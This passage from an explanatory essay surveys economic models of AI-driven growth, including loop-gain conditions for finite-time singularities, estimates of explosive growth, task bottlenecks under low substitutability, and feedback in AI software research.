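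Predicting the course of such a loop therefore requires knowing its generation time, how far that time can fall, and how much each cycle adds. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

Exponential growth can also be very fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. For chips, that would mean a doubling about every ten weeks, or a 32-fold improvement every year. Solomonoff imagined a research community a hundred times larger and compared its effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in one year. He thought any one of them might take a person years to understand.

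The slowest physical steps determine whether chip-making could speed up tenfold. A two-year cycle would have to shrink to about ten weeks, including manufacturing and testing. If manufacturing and testing took six months, even infinitely fast designers could speed up the cycle only fourfold.

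## An economy in which machines can replace workers

Falling birth rates broke the feedback loop from output to people to ideas and back to output. Machines that can do people's work could restore it. Some output would be invested in machines, which would make goods and do research, and the new ideas would raise output. Building a machine also takes less time than raising a child to adulthood, so each cycle of the new loop could be much shorter.

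### A model of automated production and research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) describe the loop with three equations in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. One is co-author Charles Jones's earlier research equation with capital added.

Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

dA/dt = S^λ·K^β·A^φ

The first equation gives output, the second gives the growth of capital, and the third gives the growth of ideas. The letters follow the chapter's notation, and several have different meanings in other models.

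| Symbol | Meaning in this model | Meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A, K | stock of ideas; capital, including machines | the same |
| L, S | workers in production; human researchers (both constant) | L is often the number of researchers |
| s, δ | share of output invested; share of capital that wears out each year | δ is the productivity of research |
| α | share of production tasks that machines do | exponent on labour in Kremer's model |
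| β | share of research tasks that machines do | how quickly ideas get harder to find |
| σ | how strongly ideas raise output | size of the shocks in Roodman's model |
| φ | how much existing ideas help research (below 1) | 1 − φ is the usual β |
| λ | duplication parameter | the same |

The idea that α and β measure shares of tasks comes from the economist Joseph Zeira. In his 1998 model, output is the product of many tasks, and either a worker or a machine can do each one. When machines take over more tasks, the exponent on capital rises and the exponent on labour falls.

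Automating part of production doesn't by itself make growth keep accelerating. If σ is 1 and ideas grow at a constant rate g set outside the model, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run. Raising α from one third to two thirds doubles that rate, but growth remains exponential. Over the past 150 years, American growth stayed steady while automation continued, without even this kind of one-time increase. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may have invented new tasks for workers as fast as machines took over the old ones.

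While people still do some of the production tasks, growth keeps accelerating only if machines help with research too. One extra doubling of ideas leads to σ/(1−α) doublings of capital, because the extra output pays for more machines, which produce still more output. Each doubling of capital then leads to β/(1−φ) doublings of ideas. The loop gain is the product of the two:

γ = [σ/(1−α)]·[β/(1−φ)]

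### Why a loop gain above 1 gives a singularity

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the chapter's original proof. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found a simpler proof, which appears in Jones (2026), *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

The proof begins by replacing capital and ideas with two new variables:

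k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

This removes K from the right-hand side of the equation for capital and A from the right-hand side of the equation for ideas. Without depreciation, the equations become

dk/dt = c1·a^n, where n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^m, where m = β/(1−α)

Here c1 and c2 are constants, and m times n equals γ. GPT-5.2 Pro eliminates k by differentiating the second equation. It is quicker to divide the first equation by the second, which gives

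c2·k^m dk = c1·a^n da

Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) becomes proportional to a^(n+1) as the two variables grow. Substituting this into the equation for a gives, for some constant C,

da/dt ≈ C·a^(1+B), where B = (γ − 1)/(m + 1)

This is the general growth equation. B is positive exactly when γ is above 1. In that case the variable a reaches infinity at a finite date, and so do ideas, capital and output. If γ is 1, growth is exponential, and if γ is below 1, it slows. Depreciation can delay the singularity but can't prevent it, because new investment eventually far exceeds the capital that wears out.

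If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is one half, then γ = 2σ, so there is a singularity if σ is above one half. With σ = 1 and no depreciation, output near the singularity grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)^7, and each doubling takes about 9% less time than the one before. An economy on this path that was growing at 2% a year would be 350 years from its singularity. Its growth rate would not pass 30% until 23 years before the singularity.

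The example also shows that the original proof's bound on growth rates is too strong, although the condition on γ is correct. Under that bound, the growth rate of the faster-growing quantity must rise at least as fast as that quantity to the power (γ − 1)/2. In the example, capital grows faster than ideas, so its growth rate should rise at least as fast as the square root of capital, but it rises only as the sixth root.

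The amount of automation needed for a singularity depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table covers the case where σ is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production as in research.

| Share of tasks that machines do | γ if 1 − φ = 0.5 | γ if 1 − φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| one third | 1 | 0.17 |
| half | 2 | 0.33 |
| three quarters | 6 | 1 |
| nine tenths | 18 | 3 |

The value in the last column is close to what Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy. With that value, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks, rather than one third. Both columns assume that doing more of one task can make up fairly well for doing less of another. If it can't, the tasks left to people hold growth back much more.

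### Ever-faster growth and infinite output

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, a finite-time singularity. They point out that people who predict a "technological singularity" don't all mean the same thing. The writer Vernor Vinge seems to have meant Type II, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity around 2045, seems to mean Type I.

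Full automation of production can give the first kind. If machines do every production task and σ is 1, output is A·K and its growth rate is

g + s·A − δ

where g is the growth rate of ideas. Suppose ideas grow at 1% a year for outside reasons, s·A starts at 10% and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output then grows at 6% in the first year and at 23% a century later. The growth rate has no upper limit, but growth is only double-exponential, because the extra output does nothing to speed up the discovery of ideas. If ideas stop growing, output grows exponentially at 5% a year.

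If machines do all the research but none of the production, growth can reach a finite-time singularity. With σ = 1, γ is 1/(1−φ), so this happens if φ is positive. That condition is demanding because ideas must get harder to find only slowly. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and warn that AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas available to find.

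That objection no longer applies if machines also do all the production. Capital then grows at a rate that rises with A, and dividing the two equations as before gives dA/dt proportional to A², whatever the value of φ. The number of machines doing research grows fast enough to compensate even if ideas get much harder to find.

| What machines do (with σ = 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All production, while ideas stay constant | exponential growth |
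| All production, while people find ideas at a constant rate | growth rate rises without limit, output always finite |
| All research, no production | infinite output at a finite date if φ is above 0 |
| Part of both | infinite output at a finite date if γ is above 1 |
| All production and part of research | infinite output at a finite date for any φ |

### Why growth might reach 30% a year

Most economists who write about AI and growth ask whether world output could grow by 30% or more a year, about ten times its recent rate, rather than whether it could become infinite. They call growth this fast "explosive growth". At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. Explosive growth can still be exponential, since a constant rate of 30% would qualify.

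Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives three reasons to take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. First, for thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. This loop sped growth up, and it could do so again with AI in place of people. Second, models built to explain the steady growth of recent times also tend to predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many such models, in which capital in effect "self-replicates". Third, the growth rate has risen greatly over history, and 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

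In a survey about growth to 2100, economists' average forecast was that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson gives the survey limited weight because it showed the economists growth rates only from the 20th century and didn't mention advanced AI. The economists also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

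Davidson also considers a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which growth stays exponential without a knife-edge condition. Research in the model has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering the market and spreading research spending more thinly, which cancels the acceleration those returns would cause. The model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson finds both implications implausible, but thinks some other market pressure might keep growth steady.

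Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reduce the argument about feedback to a short condition:

r + d > 1

The returns to research, r, are the number of times technology doubles when research input doubles once. Doubling every input that investment can increase multiplies output by 2^d. As in Roodman's account of world output, one doubling of technology eventually supports 1/(1−d) doublings of output. The loop gain is therefore r/(1−d), which is above 1 when r + d is above 1.

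Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, a value from Bloom and colleagues, so d has to be above 0.68. In Roodman's example, d was 0.9 while output could increase the population and about 0.6 once it could not. With AI workers, investment could increase labour again. If investment could increase every input, d should be 1, since an exact copy of the economy would produce as much as the original.

With d = 1 and λ = 1, the formula gives a feedback exponent of about 0.24, so each doubling of output takes about 15% less time than the last. An economy already growing at 30% a year would reach its singularity in about 14 years. However, the value of r is based on human researchers, and it might be different for machines.

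The second argument does not depend on new ideas. If AI workers can replace human ones, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital, it grows exponentially at a rate that depends on its saving rate and the cost of an AI worker. The human brain may perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and that much computing cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output would grow by about 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. If an AI worker costs $1,500, growth is about 150%.

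These rates assume that hardware barely wears out or becomes obsolete. If all capital lost 30% of its value each year, an economy that saved 20% would not grow at the middle price. It would have to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow 30% a year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Falling prices could outweigh these problems, since making AI workers ten times cheaper multiplies growth before depreciation by five. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote.

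Their third argument is that automation could cause a single, large rise in output in a short time. If output rose a hundredfold within 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period, even if it later returned to its old rate.

### A model that leaves hyperbolic growth out

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model that lets users try out their own assumptions about AI and the economy. In each simulated year, the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research on better hardware and software. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each task. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for still more computing power.

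The model also includes several obstacles to growth. Building computing capacity quickly costs disproportionately more, and the hardware loses about 30% of its value each year. Research brings smaller gains as hardware and software near their limits. Waste heat caps total computing, but at 10^15 calculations a second for each digital worker, the cap would still allow more than six quadrillion of them.

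After full automation, growth in GATE tends to become exponential because investment can then increase both labour and capital. But the model assumes that general technology stays constant. Epoch AI explains that letting AI improve it would often lead to hyperbolic growth, and that the model's method of choosing between consumption and investment can't easily handle unlimited output. GATE's exponential growth is therefore not evidence against a singularity. Epoch AI warns that leaving out AI's effect on general technology may make the results too conservative.

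With technology constant, even exponential growth in GATE depends on users not adding an input that investment cannot increase, such as land. If such an input has any lasting role in production, growth eventually slows.

### Land and energy

Every economy eventually runs short of some resource, so what matters is how much it can grow first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand almost 70-fold. If output had to grow in proportion to built-up land, it could grow at 30% a year for about 16 years. Using land and energy more efficiently would allow growth to continue for longer.

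Scarce inputs could also slow growth well before they run out. Under the condition r + d > 1, growth accelerates only if the inputs that investment can't increase, such as land and energy, have a combined weight of less than 0.32 in production. Their present weight is much smaller, but it could rise as they became scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10% to 33% chance that such inputs, including slow-growing capital, prevent explosive growth.

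### Delays in investment

Factories and power stations take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu add this to a simple model in which investment responds gradually to saving. If growth would be G without delays and the average delay is D years, actual growth is

(√(1 + 4·G·D) − 1)/(2·D)

They consider the effect small enough to ignore next to the other uncertainties. But with an average delay of two years, growth of 30% falls to 21%, which no longer counts as explosive. Growth of 100% falls to 50%. According to GATE, a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, so delays of this size are realistic.

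In this model some investment takes effect almost at once, so feedback can become arbitrarily fast. If every investment took at least some minimum time, Ord's result about generation times would rule out a singularity, but growth of 30% a year would still be possible. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached about 15%, so the 30% threshold is only double a rate that a large economy has already reached.

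### Regulation

Governments could limit the large training runs that advanced AI needs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or restrict the data it learns from. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they use so much hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military advantages would tempt countries to abandon such limits, and that better software keeps reducing the computing power a given system needs. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints.

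The British case shows that a valuable technology is hard to contain, but regulation could prevent explosive growth merely by slowing automation. If automation multiplied output by 10,000, growth would average 30% a year if the increase took 35 years, but only 12% if it took 80. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could cause a delay that long, and again put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at 10% to 33%.

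### The wish for human services

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also prefer human teachers and therapists, and if enough spending goes to such services, the limited number of people could hold back output. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of current tasks. They calculate that output would still rise eightfold even if the share were a quarter and people were reluctant to accept substitutes. If that rise took eight years, growth would average about 30% a year. They put the chance that this preference prevents explosive growth at 1% to 10%. They also point out that computing, energy use and military power could grow explosively even if measured output did not.

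Growth in measured output may be a poor guide to how fast the economy's ability to produce is growing. Measured growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that it can therefore slow down while the economy's ability to produce grows faster. Suppose 2% of spending goes on goods whose output grows by 30% a year, and the rest goes on new goods whose output grows by 2% a year. Measured growth is then 2.6%.

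### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson put the probability at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They consider explosive growth about as likely as not (33% to 66%) if AI can do nearly all economic tasks, and they think any probability below 20% is unreasonable.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own ratings of the objections could support a lower figure. They give five of the nine they discuss a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1% to 10% chance. If the nine were independent and each chance were in the middle of its range, the probability that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be only about a quarter. Erdil and Besiroglu reject independence because highly capable AI would help overcome many obstacles at once. That is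 plausible, but their estimate then depends heavily on how closely the obstacles are linked, which nobody has measured.

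## An economy in which some tasks stay slow

The model by Aghion and colleagues multiplies the outputs of all tasks together, so plenty of one task can make up fairly well for a shortage of another. Many real tasks are harder to make up for. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In 1986 the failure of brittle rubber seals, called O-rings, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, however good its other parts were. Economists call tasks that can hold back a whole process weak links or bottlenecks. In an economy that depends on them, one part can grow towards a singularity while total output grows roughly exponentially.

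### What happens when some tasks become free

The usual formula for output made from many tasks is

Y = (α1·Y1^((ε−1)/ε) + α2·Y2^((ε−1)/ε) + …)^(ε/(ε−1))

Here Y1 is the output of the first task and α1 is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. If ε is below 1, the exponent (ε−1)/ε is negative, so a task whose output goes to infinity contributes zero to the sum, and total output stays finite. If ε is 1 or more, total output becomes infinite when even one task becomes infinitely productive.

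With ε = 1/2 the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = α1/Y1 + α2/Y2 + …

The same formula gives the time a journey takes, where α1 is the length of the first stage and Y1 is the speed on it. Making one stage instantaneous saves only the time spent on that stage. A task's share of total cost corresponds to a stage's share of total travel time, so if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s).

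Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Eliminating half of all costs would double output, and eliminating 99% would multiply it by 100. Most of the gain comes at the end, because going from 98% to 99% doubles output, as eliminating the first 50% does.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the general version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε)). The table shows how much the result depends on ε.

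| Share of cost that becomes free | Output with ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| one third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for an AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of output, or half of labour's two-thirds share. With ε = 0.5, output would rise by 50%. Spread over a decade, this would add about four percentage points to annual growth, but growth would fall back afterwards. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, which matches the table's figure for ε = 0.2.

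### How an infinite part can leave the whole finite

Suppose half of an economy's initial costs go to tasks with strong feedback, whose output follows the hyperbola with a singularity at year 50. The output of the other tasks grows at 1% a year, and ε is 0.5. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each group of tasks' share of costs.

| Year | Growth of the fast part | Its share of cost | Growth of the whole economy | Total output |
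|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 25 | 4% | 39% | 2.2% | 1.56 |
| 40 | 10% | 23% | 3.1% | 2.30 |
| 49 | 100% | 3% | 4.1% | 3.16 |
| after 50 | output infinite | 0% | 1% | 3.30 at year 50, then rising |

The faster one part of the economy grows, the cheaper its output becomes and the less weight it has in the total. The whole economy's growth never exceeds 4.3%, and after year 50 it depends only on the slow tasks. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as teaching and live music take up a growing share of spending.

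In the example, the tasks in each half stay the same. If machines kept taking over tasks from the slow half, that half would hold back growth less and less. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines took over those tasks and whether they eventually took over all of them.

### Evidence that tasks complement one another

No one has directly measured ε for all tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, and most of the estimated elasticities are between 0.3 and 0.7. When wages rise, a firm can automate another task as well as use more machines for tasks that are already automated. The estimates reflect both responses, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3.

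They find further evidence in what businesses pay for computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, it should have taken a growing share of income as it became cheaper. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since dropped to about 3%.

The economist William Nordhaus used similar reasoning in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to test whether a singularity was approaching. If information technology were leading to one, people should spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, productivity growth should accelerate, and capital should receive a growing share of income as machines replace workers. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the tests were negative, and although capital's share had risen, the rise was too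 slow to suggest that one was close.

Jones and Tonetti's newer figures for American private business are also mixed. Capital's share of income was about 33% in both 1975 and 2000, then rose to 42% by 2023. At that pace, it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%. But the share for computers has fallen, and the rate at which machines take over tasks has slowed slightly since 2000. The data end in 2023, so they can hardly reflect recent AI. The fall in the share for computers also shows only that computing complements other tasks, not that machines will never do them.

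### How much past growth came from automation

To estimate how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. In their model, either a worker or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

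They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when tasks were automated. For each sector, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres or managing a factory. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers. In private business, machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

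From this rate they calculate how much faster machines improve than people:

1. A measure of how much workers contribute to output, after allowing for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. When machines take over tasks, more workers are available for each remaining one. This accounts for 1.7%/(1−0.3), or about 2.4% a year.
3. That leaves about −0.1% a year for improvements in people's own productivity and everything else, not counting education, which the official data already exclude.
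4. Total productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2% a year, and machines received 35% of income on average. They must therefore have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The second step assumes that machines tend to take over tasks where labour is expensive. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as difficult calculations, are often easy for machines. If the assumption holds, 3.6 points is a lower bound.

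They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. Productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. For motor vehicles, freezing automation in 1987 removes 57% of later productivity growth. For computers, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year, it removes 20%.

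The 87% figure is better evidence of how much automation could matter than of how much it did, because it is sensitive to ε and even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. The loss in private business falls to 57% with ε = 0.1 and rises to 134% with ε = 0.5, in which case productivity would have declined. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lower bound on their lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. They call the estimates a "heroic measurement", and in the January 2026 version of the paper they describe the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results.

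### Two simulations of the future

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for research. In their model, new ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. A fixed share of output goes to research, so automation that raises output also speeds up research. Following Bloom and colleagues, they set β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to 3.

One simulation continues the pattern of private business, where machines have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people. The other applies the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points a year to the whole economy. Each has three versions: machines eventually do every task, a small share of tasks is never automated, or the share that machines do approaches 100% without reaching it.

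| | Private business continues | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If people always keep some tasks | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | no singularity |
| If machines approach full automation without reaching it | growth rises slowly towards 19% a year | singularity shortly before 2060 |
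| If machines do every task | singularity in the distant future | singularity shortly before 2060 |

The loop gain explains the difference. It is simplest to calculate when automation approaches completion but never reaches it, because machines' share of income then settles at about 36%. In the private-business simulation, one doubling of ideas leads to about 2.8 doublings of output, including the output of the extra capital that the added output pays for. Each doubling of output doubles research spending, which produces a third of a doubling of ideas, so the loop gain is about 0.95. In the computer-industry simulation, a doubling of ideas improves machines much more, and the gain is about 2.

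With a gain of 0.95 and a population growing at 1% a year, growth in the private-business simulation approaches 0.95 × 1%/(1 − 0.95) = 19% a year, which is exponential but extremely fast. Growth approaches this rate so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. All three versions look practically the same for about 75 years, although one leads to infinite output and another to near stagnation. We therefore can't infer from past growth rates whether some tasks will always need people.

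### How sensitive the dates are

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the loop gain:

loop gain ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−ε))/3%

where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people improve, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With ε = 0.3, the gain exceeds 1 if x is above 1.75%, and ChatGPT's answers put x at 1.7%. If ε is 0.2 instead, the gain falls to about 0.88, and if it is 0.5, the gain rises to 1.3.

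Jones and Tonetti have already changed ε. In slides from January 2026, they used 0.5, got a loop gain of 1.4 and put the singularity 178 years away. They calculated that time with the formula for a single growing quantity, 1/(0.40 × 1.4%). Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarises a talk they gave in February, likewise reports infinite income in about two centuries if machines do every task. By March, they had lowered ε to 0.3, and the version that approaches full automation no longer had a singularity.

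The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. The January forecast put output in 2060 at 19% above its old trend, compared with 13% in the March forecast. In revised simulations that Jones presented in May, growth in the computer-industry case reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%. The date depends mostly on whether future automation resembles private business or the computer industry, and we can't tell which from the historical data.

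### Whether AI will follow past rates of automation

A tractor or a spreadsheet takes over only a few kinds of task, and the rest need other inventions. An AI that could learn any task would not need a new invention for each one. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI began to break the historical pattern about a decade ago, when systems became able to transfer what they had learned between tasks, but that the change is still too small to affect data ending between 2017 and 2023.

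Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that the economy needs for growth, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger also thinks ε will matter little once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than human labour.

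The objection's arithmetic is correct. If machines can do every task, no slow human task remains to limit output, however low ε is. But even in the computer-industry simulation, machines at first take over only 4% of the remaining tasks a year. At a constant 4%, people would still do more than a third of their present tasks after 25 years. An AI that could do any task might take over tasks much faster, but the blogger's date depends on robots soon matching people at general physical work. The blogger infers this mainly from progress on cognitive tasks, so the forecast is much less certain than the objection.

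Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the parameters for research may change too. AI could help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and it could direct their efforts better. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research before the rest of the economy has changed.

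Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. Machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already fully replace workers in any task they take over, so this addition would matter mainly if digital workers could enter new tasks faster than earlier machines did. It might matter more to change the model's assumption that a computer does not make a worker better at the same task. If people and AI did the slow tasks together, better AI would also raise productivity in the weak links that people still handle.

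### Moving people and research to the scarce tasks

The table of free tasks assumes that the output of every other task stays the same, but workers whose tasks became free could move to the remaining ones. If labour did all the work and anyone could do any task equally well, output in Jones and Tonetti's equations would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−ε)). With ε = 0.5, output would then quadruple instead of doubling if tasks that make up half of all costs became free. With ε = 0.3, it would rise by 78% instead of 19% if tasks that make up a third of costs became free. Real workers can't switch so easily. A programmer, for example, may make a poor electrician. But if many workers can switch, the figures in the table are too low. The two simulations already let workers move.

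Research in the model can't concentrate on the scarce tasks, because every new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion. Coey points out that companies would have a strong incentive to work on these bottlenecks. In the example of the fast and slow halves, the slow tasks take up 97% of all costs by year 49, so an improvement there is worth far more than a similar one in the fast half.

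Theoretical models give this objection some support. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) studies a model in which firms need data to automate tasks. When tasks complement one another, firms put more capital into the tasks they have little data on, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks could easily replace one another, capital might flow to the tasks with plenty of data and produce even more data there, leaving the rest unautomated. So although complementarity makes bottlenecks more damaging, it also makes them more profitable to remove. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another new model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

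The bottlenecks might still take a long time to disappear. Spending more on a hard task doesn't guarantee that anyone can automate it, and one essential task that stays slow is enough to limit output. But Jones and Tonetti probably underestimate how fast the economy would adapt if a few tasks became extremely expensive.

### Why organisations may set the pace

Besides weak links, Jones cites economic history as a reason faster growth may arrive later than people expect. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Radiologists do many tasks besides reading scans,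 and automating some tasks can make the others more valuable. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to combine features of both.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, the open-ended tasks are likely to be the weak links.

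Electric power shows why organisations can be slow to benefit from a new technology. Early factories often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In testimony to the United States Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data because businesses first had to adapt their processes.

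A low elasticity of substitution limits how much output rises when machines take over some of the tasks, whereas slow reorganisation mainly makes that rise take longer. It therefore lengthens the generation time of the loop from output to investment and back. If that time could never fall below some minimum, Ord's result would again rule out a singularity.

The delay may also be shorter than it was for earlier technologies. AI could help firms redesign their work, which electric motors could not do, and new firms could build their operations around AI from the start. Staff, customers and regulators would still need time to accept the changes. The argument for a delay applies least to AI companies' own research on software, because much of that work already happens on computers and researchers can start using a new system without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

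## AI systems that improve AI software

AI software means everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the training algorithms, the data, the methods for adjusting a trained system and the programs that let it use tools. Better software lets the same chips run a more capable system, or more copies of an existing one. If these systems do AI research, they may find still better software. This loop needs no new factories or power stations, so it could run much faster than the loops in chip-making or the wider economy.

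Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

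### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the fixed amount of computing power that runs AI researchers. The number of researchers is then L = C·A. Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with B = λ − β. Growth accelerates towards a singularity only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Here r is also the loop gain, because each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers.

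The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes 30 days and λ is 1.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 (days) | r = 1 (days) | r = 1.5 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Third | 54 | 30 | 19 |
| Fourth | 73 | 30 | 15 |
| Fifth | 98 | 30 | 12 |
| All five | 296 | 150 | 100 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 145 |

Even with r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient within ten months. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with a year of recent progress from software, chips and higher spending combined.

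As with chips, duplicated work slows the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, instead of 79%, and the singularity comes after 275 days.

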